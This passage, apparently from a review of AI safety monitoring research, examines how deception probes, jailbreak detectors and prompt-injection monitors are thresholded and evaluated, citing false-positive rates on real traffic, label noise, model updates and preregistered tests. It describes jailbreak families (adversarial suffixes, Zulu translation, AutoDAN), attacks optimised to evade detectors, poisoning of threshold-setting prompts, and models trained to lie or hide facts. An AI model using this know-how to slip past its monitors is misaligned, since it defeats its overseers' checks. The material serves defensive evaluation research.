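| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to follow general instructions | 0.90–0.95 | 15–35% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, trained to use tools | 0.72–0.83 | 50–60% |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 47% of its calls wrong, mostly by supplying the wrong type of data, while Hermes got about 16% wrong, with a more even mix of mistakes. One frequent mistake may be easier to detect with a probe than several rare ones, which offers an alternative to the paper's suggestion that probes work better on models with general training.

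### Which harmless cases to compare with

A deception probe might respond partly to the situation rather than to deception itself. When a model honestly tells its boss about a suspicious trade, its activations will probably still reflect insider trading, rules and a possible cover-up. If the harmless cases are all on unrelated topics, such as a recipe for lentil soup, a probe can do well just by recognising situations in which deception would be tempting.

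Suppose a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1 in every group, with a mean of 0 for ordinary chat, 1.5 for honest answers in tempting situations and 4 for deceptive answers. (The numbers are invented.) The TPR at "1% FPR" then depends on which harmless group sets the threshold:

| Group used to set a 1% FPR | Threshold | FPR on ordinary chat | FPR on tempted but honest answers | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
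| Ordinary chat | 2.33 | 1% | 20% | 95% |
| Tempted but honest answers | 3.83 | 0.006% | 1% | 57% |

The probe and the deceptive answers are the same in both rows. A paper could truthfully report either 95% or 57%.

The right comparison depends on how the monitor is used. If only one conversation in 1,000 is tempting, a 20% FPR on those conversations adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall FPR, so ordinary chat is a reasonable basis for setting a general chatbot monitor's threshold. An auditor who examines only suspicious trades would have to use the second row, as would a researcher who wants to claim that the probe detects deception itself. Papers should ideally report both, since scoring a second set of harmless cases takes little work once the probe exists.

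Cooney and colleagues built a more closely matched comparison. They asked models the same trivia questions twice, once with a prompt that encouraged honesty and once with a prompt that encouraged lying, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Because the questions are the same, a probe can't identify lies by their topic, but the prompts differ, so it could still succeed by recognising an instruction to lie. The roughly 5,000 answers also come from only 64 prompts of each kind, so the test may have far fewer than 5,000 independent examples.

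Removing ambiguous cases also makes a comparison easier. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and McKenzie and colleagues dropped everything from 4 to 7. Real traffic includes messages in that range, and they are presumably the most likely to score close to the threshold. A 1% FPR on clearly low-stakes messages is weak evidence of how many ambiguous messages would raise an alarm. This problem has no simple fix, because people may disagree about whether an alarm on a message rated 5 is a mistake.

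### Doubtful deception labels

For deception, it can be unclear which cases belong in the harmful group. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Chughtai also co-wrote the paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

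- A model may have learned a reflex. If developers train it to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.
- It may be playing a role. In one benchmark, a secret service agent has reason to lie to the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. The insider-trading test has the same problem, because the prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot.
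- The prompt may change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen may have been false but sincere.

Wrong labels can limit the measured TPR from both sides. If a share η of the cases labelled deceptive is really honest, then

measured TPR = (1 − η) · true TPR + η · FPR.

If 20% of the cases labeled deceptive were harmless role-play, a perfect detector of strategic deception would get a TPR of about 80% at 1% FPR. A cruder probe that also responds to role-play could get 100% and rank above it. A very high TPR on doubtful labels therefore doesn't clearly show that a probe detects strategic deception well.

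If some deceptive cases are labelled honest, the earlier limit TPR ≤ α / ε applies, where α is the false-positive budget and ε is the mislabelled share. Labels based on a model's written reasoning can contain this error. Smith and colleagues point out that under such labelling, deception is labelled honest whenever the model doesn't put it into words, so a probe that detected unspoken deception would appear to raise false alarms. They think this labelling is sound for current models but may not remain so.

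Label errors don't show up in the results if the probe makes the same errors. In a sample of messages from the tests by McKenzie and colleagues, human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 87% and with each other on only 78%. The probe detected 43% of high-stakes messages at 1% FPR, which by the limit α / ε is possible only if at most about 2.3% of the "low-stakes" messages scored like typical high-stakes ones. The disputed messages may be borderline cases with moderate scores. But GPT-4o also labelled the training data, so the probe may have learned its judgments, including the questionable ones, in which case the 43% measures agreement with GPT-4o.

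Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels for lies. They trained 13 models to hide something and used the models' written reasoning to check that they knew the truth. One model, for example, believed the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The harmless questions used for comparison were similar, but were about things the model really didn't know, such as the user's hair colour.

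Detectors that used activations or word probabilities did much worse here. Their median balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of harmless cases without an alarm, fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. Cooney and colleagues don't report these results at a fixed FPR, but a balanced accuracy of 0.65 means that the TPR exceeds the FPR by only 30 percentage points. If no other threshold gives a larger gap, the TPR at 1% FPR is at most 31%.

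This is probably the strongest evidence that success at detecting prompted lies doesn't carry over to lies a model has learned in training. However, to verify beliefs, the researchers selected models whose written reasoning revealed what they were hiding. This affects the comparison with a language model that read that reasoning and scored 0.82.

### Thresholds read off the test set

Benchmarks usually set the threshold on the same harmless cases they use to report the FPR, so the stated 1% isn't a measurement. They are still useful for comparing probes if every probe is tested on the same cases and the test set is large enough. For example, the difference between 43% and 55% in the high-stakes study is a reason to send uncertain cases from the probe to a language model.

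These benchmark results give stronger grounds for rejecting a probe than for approving one. The high-stakes probes missed more than half of the high-stakes cases at 1% FPR, even though the researchers had removed ambiguous messages and could set the threshold using the test data. The same probes are unlikely to do better without those advantages, and a later re-test on high-stakes inputs checks this with alarm rules fixed in advance. A deception probe that catches 73% of deceptive responses at 1% FPR on ordinary chat is promising enough to test further. Before using it, an operator would need to measure its actual FPR on fresh traffic, including honest answers in situations where a lie would have been convenient.

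## Experiments that move jailbreak detectors to real user traffic

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. They set thresholds on one collection of harmless prompts, then measured false-positive rates (FPRs) on others, including prompts that real users had typed into chatbots.

The tests cover four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. Four of the detectors use the model's internals:

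- The *linear probe* takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer.
- *MTK* (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics) looks up which harmless and harmful reference prompts are nearest to the new prompt at each layer, and gives a high score if the pattern across layers is unusual for a harmless prompt.
- *GradSafe* compares the prompt's gradients, which show how training on it would change the model's weights, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
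- *HiddenDetect* measures how closely the activations at the end of the prompt point in a direction associated with refusals.

For comparison, the researchers added *windowed perplexity*, which scores how improbable each stretch of text is to a language model and doesn't use activations.

The attacks come from twelve families. SAA and nanoGCG add suffixes, Zulu translates the request into Zulu, AutoDAN evolves prompt templates, and DrAttack splits the request into parts. PAIR and TAP use another language model to refine the prompt, and three versions of PAP rephrase it persuasively. IJP contains jailbreaks found in the wild, and JailJudge comes from a benchmark. The linear probe was trained on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, none of which came from the attacks in the test.

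### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, introduced MTK and reported that on Llama-2 it caught 95% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 5%. Their harmless prompts came from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. Tehabsim and colleagues got a similar result when they set the threshold on 200 Dolly prompts. MTK caught 39 of 42 nanoGCG prompts (93%), and its FPR on other Dolly prompts was close to 5%. (They couldn't repeat the original test exactly, because the published code leaves out the threshold-setting step. They also note that MTK's main evaluation used some real user prompts.)

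The same thresholds did much worse on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. MTK's FPR on its harmless prompts was 23.6% on Llama-2, 11.6% on Llama-3, 27.2% on Mistral and 25.2% on Vicuna, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the budget. The linear probe had the same problem:

| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Mean TPR, Dolly threshold | Mean TPR, ToxicChat threshold |
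|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The mean TPR is the average detection rate over the twelve families. Setting the threshold on real user prompts instead of Dolly lowers it by 20 to 36 percentage points, so much of the detection at the Dolly threshold depended on a false-positive rate above the budget.

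A threshold based on 200 prompts can exceed its budget by chance, but rarely by this much. With ten prompts above the threshold, the true FPR is below about 8.3% in 95% of samples under the Beta distribution described earlier. Measuring the FPR on 500 new prompts adds variation and raises the limit to about 9%, the bound that Tehabsim and colleagues use. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceed that bound. On WildChat, 19 of 20 exceed the 5% budget, and the exception, HiddenDetect on Mistral, also detects hardly any attacks at that threshold.

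To rule out sample size as the cause, the researchers also set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly sample. The FPR was still lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of prompt used to set the threshold matters.

Dolly prompts tend to get lower scores than real user prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, this may be partly because 300 of their 800 harmless reference prompts also come from Dolly, although the researchers removed those exact prompts from the threshold-setting data. But windowed perplexity uses no reference prompts and still had an FPR of 12 to 17% on ToxicChat, so another likely reason is that real prompts are more varied than curated instructions.

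Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the high false-positive rates (FPRs). If MTK's true FPR on Llama-2 were 5%, about a fifth of the ToxicChat prompts labeled harmless would have to be harmful to produce the measured 23.6%. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak also made little difference.

Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but not perfectly. An operator without its own traffic is therefore better off setting the threshold on public user prompts than on curated instructions, and will still need to check the FPR after launch.

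### Attack families that slip under the threshold

After Tehabsim and colleagues reset MTK's threshold on ToxicChat, its FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%, close to the 5% budget. Some attack families then went almost undetected, even though MTK ranked them well above most harmless prompts:

| Model | Attack family | AUROC | TPR at 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% |
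| Llama-2 | Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Mistral | DrAttack | 0.928 | 12.4% |

The scores for SAA on Llama-2 show how this can happen. The threshold flagged 27 of 500 harmless prompts (5.4%) and 57 of 500 SAA prompts (11.4%). A slightly lower threshold would have flagged 38 harmless prompts (7.6%) and all 500 SAA prompts, because the other 443 SAA prompts score within a narrow range that contains only 11 harmless prompts.

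The AUROC is high either way because every SAA prompt scores higher than at least 462 of the 500 harmless prompts (92.4%). If the scores for SAA and harmless prompts had followed two bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, the TPR at this FPR would have been about 73%.

An operator could catch this family on Llama-2 by accepting about 40% more false alarms. Detection also depends heavily on which harmless prompts are sampled to set the threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a 5% false-positive budget, the true FPR is between about 3.8% and 6.5% in 95% of samples, and detection of this family may vary greatly across that range. The near-total miss on Llama-3 depends less on the sample.

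The published SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request, so the researchers built a larger set with 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Without the SAA suffixes, it caught 93.5% of the same requests on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3. The suffixes therefore hide most of these requests from MTK, even though they weren't designed to evade it.

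### Detection at a 1% budget

The researchers also set thresholds for a budget of 1%. The linear probe did better on average than the other internal detectors on every model except Vicuna, where MTK caught 36.9%. Its full results, with thresholds from real user prompts, are:

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC, 12 families | 0.950 | 0.938 | 0.881 | 0.889 |
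| Mean TPR at 1% budget | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| Mean TPR at 5% budget | 70.5% | 68.3% | 50.6% | 40.3% |
| AUROC for SAA | 0.882 | 0.586 | 0.968 | 0.885 |
| TPR for SAA at 1% budget | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TPR for SAA at 5% budget | 0.2% | 0% | 46.6% | 0% |
| Realized FPR at 1% budget | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Realized FPR at 5% budget | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.8% | about 5% |

The 41.6% on Llama-3 is the highest mean detection rate of any internal detector at the 1% FPR limit. The probe might detect more at an FPR of exactly 1%, because its realized FPR was only 0.4%. But that is 2 false alarms in 500 prompts, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.05% to 1.4%, so the true FPR could be above 1%. The mean also weights every attack family equally, although one PAP version has only 19 prompts and SAA has 500.

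These averages combine families with very different detection rates. With false positives limited to 1%, no internal detector caught more than 10% of SAA prompts on any model. Windowed perplexity caught all of them on three models and 25% on Vicuna, presumably because the suffixes are such unusual text. Its mean detection rate over all twelve families was only 9 to 17%, so it would be useful mainly alongside an internal detector, and false positives from both would then count toward the same limit.

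### Ranking failures and threshold failures

A detector can miss an attack family in two ways, which need different fixes. In a *ranking failure*, attacks generally don't score higher than harmless prompts. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.09, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the linear probe's was 0.586, only slightly above it. Allowing slightly more false positives would catch almost no additional attacks here, and the detector needs better training data or a different signal.

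In a *threshold failure*, attacks score above most harmless prompts but below the few that determine the threshold. MTK's results for SAA on the Llama models are threshold failures. A somewhat larger budget can help, as it did on Llama-2. Training that lowers the scores of the highest-scoring harmless prompts can also help.

Threshold failures were common across the internal detectors. At a 5% false-positive budget, 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20%. Nine combinations still did when SAA was excluded, and Zulu was among the missed families in eight of them.

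### Changing the reference examples

MTK's scores depend on its reference prompts. At each layer, it finds the *k* harmless references nearest to the new prompt and takes their mean rank among all references. It then applies an *isolation forest*, a method for finding outliers, to the means from the different layers. If *k* = 3 and the four nearest references at a layer are, in order, harmless, harmful, harmless and harmless, the harmless ones have ranks 1, 3 and 4. Their mean rank is about 2.67, but it would be 2 without the harmful reference. Adding or removing a harmful reference can therefore change a prompt's score.

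The published code picks the references at random, using a fixed seed for each model. Tehabsim and colleagues reran it with 49 or 50 other seeds per model. Mean AUROC varied little, but detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0 to 100%, even when they redrew only the references and kept the test prompts fixed. The published seed for Mistral gives 100%, while the median is 30%. The published seeds ranked first by mean AUROC on three models and second on Llama-2. The researchers draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen, but results from a single favourable seed will tend to overstate the detector's performance.

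To see whether particular references cause such changes, they replaced 200 of the 800 harmful references with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which were in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold each time. Each cell gives the TPR for SAA, followed by the mean TPR for the other eleven families, at a 5% budget:

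| References | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| Ordinary replacements | 0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| SAA-like replacements | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Mean detection over all twelve families still rose from about 72% to 75%, so the change might be worthwhile for an operator who expects SAA attacks. In two variants with other SAA-like replacements, the average for the other families fell to 72.8% and 76.2%. On Mistral, the change would make the detector much worse, because detection of SAA fell and detection of the other families dropped from 47.2% to 9.5%. On Llama-2, ordinary replacements reduced detection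 of the other families by about as much as the SAA-like ones, so the loss there may be unrelated to SAA.

The harmful references for Llama-2 included three formatting errors, which often ranked near SAA prompts. Over 50 draws, the AUROC for SAA tended to rise with the number of these errors (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUROC, though the errors contributed less to the low TPR at the 5% budget.

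These experiments show that the choice of examples can determine which attacks a detector catches. The SAA-like references came from the same family as the test prompts, so the results don't show whether adding examples protects against new attacks.

### How far the results apply

The attackers in these tests used published prompts and didn't adapt them to the detectors. When Zhang and colleagues optimised attacks against HiddenDetect, its TPR fell almost to zero on Llama-2 and Vicuna, while MTK still caught 85% of attacks optimised against it. Real attackers may therefore evade the detectors more often than Tehabsim and colleagues found.

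Their TPR also measures detection of attack prompts, whether or not the attacks would have worked. They tried to measure harmful answers too, but a manual check of 40 answers that an automatic evaluator had judged harmful found only 3 that met a stricter standard of usable harm. The harmless labels for WildChat were also assigned automatically.

Comparisons between detectors need some caution because the researchers used MTK's own code, but had to adapt GradSafe for three of the models and used an adapted version of HiddenDetect. All four models are also small and several years old. A detector for a larger model might rank attacks better, but a threshold set on curated prompts could still be too low for real traffic.

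### Other data sets

A threshold can also be too strict for new data. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, where harmless and harmful prompts share alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about killing a computer process and killing a person. Thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34% of toxic prompts from the OR-Bench collection. Part of the loss occurred because the probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones less reliably on OR-Bench, where the AUROC was 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest.

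The FPR depended even more on the choice of prompts. At their default threshold, a predicted probability of 0.5, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29 to 42% of harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes a similar problem. With thresholds carried over from other data, its main probes blocked most harmless requests that matched harmful ones in topic. Some alternative classifiers blocked fewer of the harmless requests but missed many harmful ones.

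### After a model update

Developers often replace a model while the kinds of prompt it receives stay the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests what happens if the old probe and threshold stay in place. Shire and Kim trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts, set thresholds for a 1% budget, and applied both unchanged to the next version of the model. They ran 18 tests, one for each of 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, plus two that repeated an update on a second data set.

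The FPR at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, switching from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version raised the FPR from 1.01% to 15.12%. The TPR also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, so an operator who looked only at the TPR would have thought the monitor had improved. A later Mistral update cut the TPR from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any test.

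This is possible because an update can shift or stretch all the scores while hardly changing their order. Shire and Kim checked whether the mean and spread of the harmless scores were enough to explain the change in FPR. They gave the old scores the new mean and spread, then counted how many exceeded the threshold. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, this matched the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73% when they adjusted only the mean. The calculation uses scores from after the update, so it can't predict the change.

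Eight of the ten large increases occurred in the first group of nine tests, which mostly covered updates from base models to chat models. The other two occurred in the second group of nine, which started mainly from chat models. The groups also differed in data and prompt format, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

The fix is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold. In the first group, this brought the average FPR back to within 2% of its target (for example, 0.98% instead of 1%). Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee the original detection rate. After the Mistral-7B update with the largest increase, the TPR at the reset threshold was 35.1%, down from 39.6%. The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study, *The base case*, in which resetting a threshold restored the FPR only when the harmless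 prompts came from the same population as those used to validate it.

An attacker could also tamper with the stored prompts used to set the threshold. Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts with the highest-scoring harmful ones. These ten accounted for the entire 1% of false positives allowed, so the reset threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Resetting the threshold isn't enough if the update also changes how the probe ranks prompts. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes on two models after quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, and after fine-tuning. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of tests after quantisation, but in 43 to 54% after fine-tuning, depending on the method. Across all updates, the median fall in AUROC for high-stakes probes was 0.014, while the median TPR at 1% FPR fell by 11.7 percentage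 points. The TPR figure is much less precise, because each probe had at most about 150 harmless test prompts, so a 1% FPR allows only one false alarm.

Duan may have found larger losses in AUROC partly because Duan's figures cover six layers, including some that an operator might not choose, whereas Shire and Kim's 18 tests use the layer that worked best before the update. On other layers, Shire and Kim also found falls in AUROC of up to 0.11. To repair the ranking, Duan used unlabeled prompts to map the new model's activations back to those of the old one. This recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, or brought AUROC above 0.70, in all 111 cases that needed repair. When Shire and Kim tried such mappings, the FPR at the old threshold often remained off by a factor of more than 1.5 in either direction, so an operator who repairs the ranking this way still has to check the threshold.

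## Tests of alarm rules fixed in advance

A true-positive rate (TPR) read off a finished ROC curve tends to be too high, because the same cases are used to set the threshold and measure the TPR. The usual rule takes the highest TPR whose measured false-positive rate (FPR) doesn't exceed 1%. *Stemma* (2026), a paper on tracing which language models derive from which, defines its metric this way. With 100 harmless test cases, the rule puts the threshold at the second-highest harmless score. The true FPR at that threshold averages about 2%, by the Beta distribution described earlier. The bell-curve monitor with s = 1 and an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50% of harmful cases at an FPR of 1% and 61% at 2%, so a paper could overstate its TPR by several points even if its code is correct.

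Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this kind of bias on real patients. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, treated the pool as the whole population, and drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes. In samples of 100 people, the cutoff that looked best ranged from 2 to 21 points, and the measured TPR at that cutoff was on average 6.4 percentage points too high. In samples of 1,000, the measured TPR was on average 1.8 percentage points too high. When they fixed the cutoff at 8 beforehand, the average error was below one percentage point at every sample size. They chose cutoffs by the Youden index, not by a false-positive budget, so the bias for safety monitors may be larger or smaller.

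In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compares text-based prompt-injection detectors at a 1% false-positive rate and notes that picking the threshold on the same data used to evaluate them "favors the detectors". Under *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, dental researchers should state whether they set a cutoff before the study or after seeing the data.

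Besides choosing the threshold after seeing the results, a researcher can try several probes and report the best, or pick the alarm unit that makes the results look most favorable. In Liu's comparison, the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs, but 69% of harmless tasks contained at least one flagged output. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) proposes that researchers declare their analysis plan before carrying it out, as many psychologists and medical researchers already do.

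Declaring the success criterion in advance also matters, because without one a marginal result might pass for a modest success. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) required in advance that a detector built on activations beat simple baselines in at least 12 of 20 domains. An early calculation gave 13, but it had accidentally left out one baseline, and one domain had passed only because of a rounding error. The corrected count was 11, so the detector failed.

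A plan fixed in advance can still test the wrong thing. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) fixed their probe and five acceptance criteria before training on real data. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.998 at recognising screenshots with a malicious banner. In later checks, which they label as unplanned, they found that the probe didn't clearly rank malicious banners above banners of gibberish in the same place.

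### Gao's four settings

Gao applies these precautions to monitors on model internals. Before looking at any detection rates, Gao fixed what each monitor should predict, when it must raise the alarm, what counts as one case, which text-based monitor it has to beat and how to set its threshold. The study covers four settings:

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Alarm unit | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
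| High-stakes inputs | Whether an input is high-stakes | One input | Retrospective |
| Refusal prediction | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse | One request | Retrospective |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out injected instructions | Ten attempts at one task under one attack | Prospective |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | One task template | Prospective |

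Gao's prospective results are stronger evidence than the retrospective ones. In the retrospective settings, Gao fixed the data splits and thresholds but had seen earlier results on the same benchmarks. In the prospective settings, Gao fixed everything before the agents produced the test runs, used those runs once, and kept the failed ones.

In each setting, the tests compare a text-only monitor, an activation-only monitor and a joint monitor that combines their scores. The text monitor for high-stakes inputs uses only words. The text monitors in the other settings also use forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which makes them harder to outperform.

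Gao used the Beta bound at 95% confidence to set thresholds for false-positive budgets of 5% and 10%, and required a true-positive rate of at least 80% at both.

### High-stakes inputs and refusals

Activations help in both retrospective settings. Each of the last two columns gives the realized FPR followed by the TPR:

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% / 37.8% | 5.0% / 66.6% |
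| High-stakes inputs | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| High-stakes inputs | Joint | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| Refusal prediction | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61.3% | 11.8% / 74.1% |
| Refusal prediction | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| Refusal prediction | Joint | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |

On high-stakes inputs, adding activations to the text monitor increased the TPR by 26.5 percentage points at the 5% budget (95% interval 15.3 to 42.7). The gain at the 10% budget was 7.6 points (−1.9 to 22.1), which could be due to chance. On refusals, the gains were 10.6 points (7.5 to 13.9) at the 5% budget and 4.1 points (1.2 to 6.9) at the 10% budget, and the joint monitor also raised fewer false alarms than the text monitor.

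The interval understates the uncertainty in the large gain on high-stakes inputs. Gao set the thresholds on only 69 harmless inputs, so each threshold for the 5% budget is the highest score among them. A different set of 69 inputs could have moved the text monitor's threshold and the joint monitor's by different amounts. The interval doesn't include that variation because Gao computed it at the locked thresholds. The text monitor happened to get a very strict threshold, with a realized FPR of 0.3%.

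The small sample also helps explain why the joint monitor missed the 80% requirement. A threshold set at the highest of 69 harmless scores has a true FPR of 1.4% on average, far below the 5% the budget allows. The threshold for the 10% budget gave a realized FPR of 2.3% and a TPR of 74.2%, so on these test data the monitor's TPR would be at least 74.2% at an FPR of 5%. Setting thresholds with more harmless inputs might have brought the TPR close to 80% without any change to the probe.

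These inputs apparently come from the medical reports that McKenzie and colleagues used, since Gao groups them by medical specialty and the percentages fit 302 inputs of each kind. The activation monitor achieved a TPR of 50% at a realized FPR of 1%, slightly above the original study's average of 43% at 1% FPR across six test sets. Fixing the threshold in advance therefore didn't cause a large drop in performance here, although one test set is a weak basis for comparison.

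For refusals, the overlap mentioned earlier between test and training requests includes 52 requests that Gao used to set thresholds. On the 762 requests that didn't overlap, the joint monitor still caught 70.7% and 77.4% of refusals at the two budgets, or 8.3 and 3.4 percentage points more than the text monitor. The intervals for both differences exclude zero, so the overlap doesn't explain the gain.

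A better text monitor could reduce these gains. Gao points out that a fixed model computes its activations entirely from the text it reads. The activations therefore contain no information about the outcome beyond what is in the text, and a text monitor could in principle run the same computation and raise the same alarms. The gains show that a probe can extract some of that information more easily than the text monitors in the comparison did.

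### AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates applications such as banking, email and Slack, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data an agent reads. Gao's monitors examine the agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, right after it reads the hidden instructions, to predict whether it will carry out the attacker's task.

Gao ran each case, a combination of a user task and an attack, ten times because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run. A case's harmless score is the highest score among attempts in which the agent ignored the attack, and its harmful score is the highest among attempts in which the agent obeyed it. Suppose a case has nine harmless attempts, the highest scoring 0.7, and one harmful attempt scoring 0.6. At a threshold of 0.65, this case counts as both a false alarm and a missed attack.

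Of 1,190 planned runs, 1,165 finished, and 602 reached the point at which the monitor acts. Those 602 runs gave 75 cases with a harmless score and 38 with a harmful score, and 31 cases had both. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 cases with a harmful score and added no runs afterwards, so the test is labelled *support-insufficient* in the study.

| Monitor | False alarms, 5% budget | Detections, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Detections, 10% budget |
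|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations at the last token | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Joint | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations averaged over the text | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

The monitor in the last row had the highest AUROC, 0.922, but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% budget. The two figures use different units: the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold must exceed the highest score from nearly every harmless case, taken over up to ten attempts. Gao therefore leaves this monitor out of a plot of AUROC against TPR. The other three monitors had case-level AUROCs of only 0.79 to 0.80, so their low detection at the 5% budget is less surprising.

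At the 10% budget, those three monitors had realized FPRs of 18.7% to 20.0%. The activation monitor's threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 harmless scores. If the test cases had come from the same distribution, that threshold would have produced about 3.7 false alarms among 75 cases on average, and the chance of 14 or more would have been 0.17%. Gao concludes that the harmless test cases differed from those used to set the threshold, although both came from the same benchmark and the same agent.

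Shared user tasks may also explain the excess false alarms. Liu counts 97 user tasks in a later version of AgentDojo, while Gao's three data splits contain 583 cases, so many cases probably share a task. As with near-duplicate prompts, the 100 harmless cases may then amount to fewer independent examples, which would raise the probability of 14 false alarms above 0.17%. An operator would still have exceeded the budget, but the remedy would be to sample more tasks and count each task as one unit.

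The results also depend on the number of attempts. At the 5% false-positive budget, the text monitor caught 5% of harmful cases with ten attempts per case, but 36% with one attempt and a threshold set for single attempts. More attempts give harmless cases more chances to produce a high score, which pushes the threshold up. But single-attempt results are unreliable too, since the text monitor's TPR at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94% when Gao repeated the analysis on each of the ten attempts separately. An operator whose agent gets only one attempt per task can't rely on the ten-attempt figures.

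Adding activations to the text monitor brought no measurable improvement in this test. Gao had seen signs of this before the test, on the training cases, where the joint monitor had a slightly lower AUROC than the text monitor (0.888 against 0.902, with each case scored by a monitor that hadn't trained on it). The negative result is more credible because Gao ran the planned test anyway.

Probes can detect attacks on AgentDojo, however. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained probes to recognise when an agent has just read injected text, even if it doesn't obey. They set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the applications used for training, without looking at test labels. On new tasks in the same applications, the probes flagged a median of 95% of successful attacks across six models. In new applications,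 the median was 82%.

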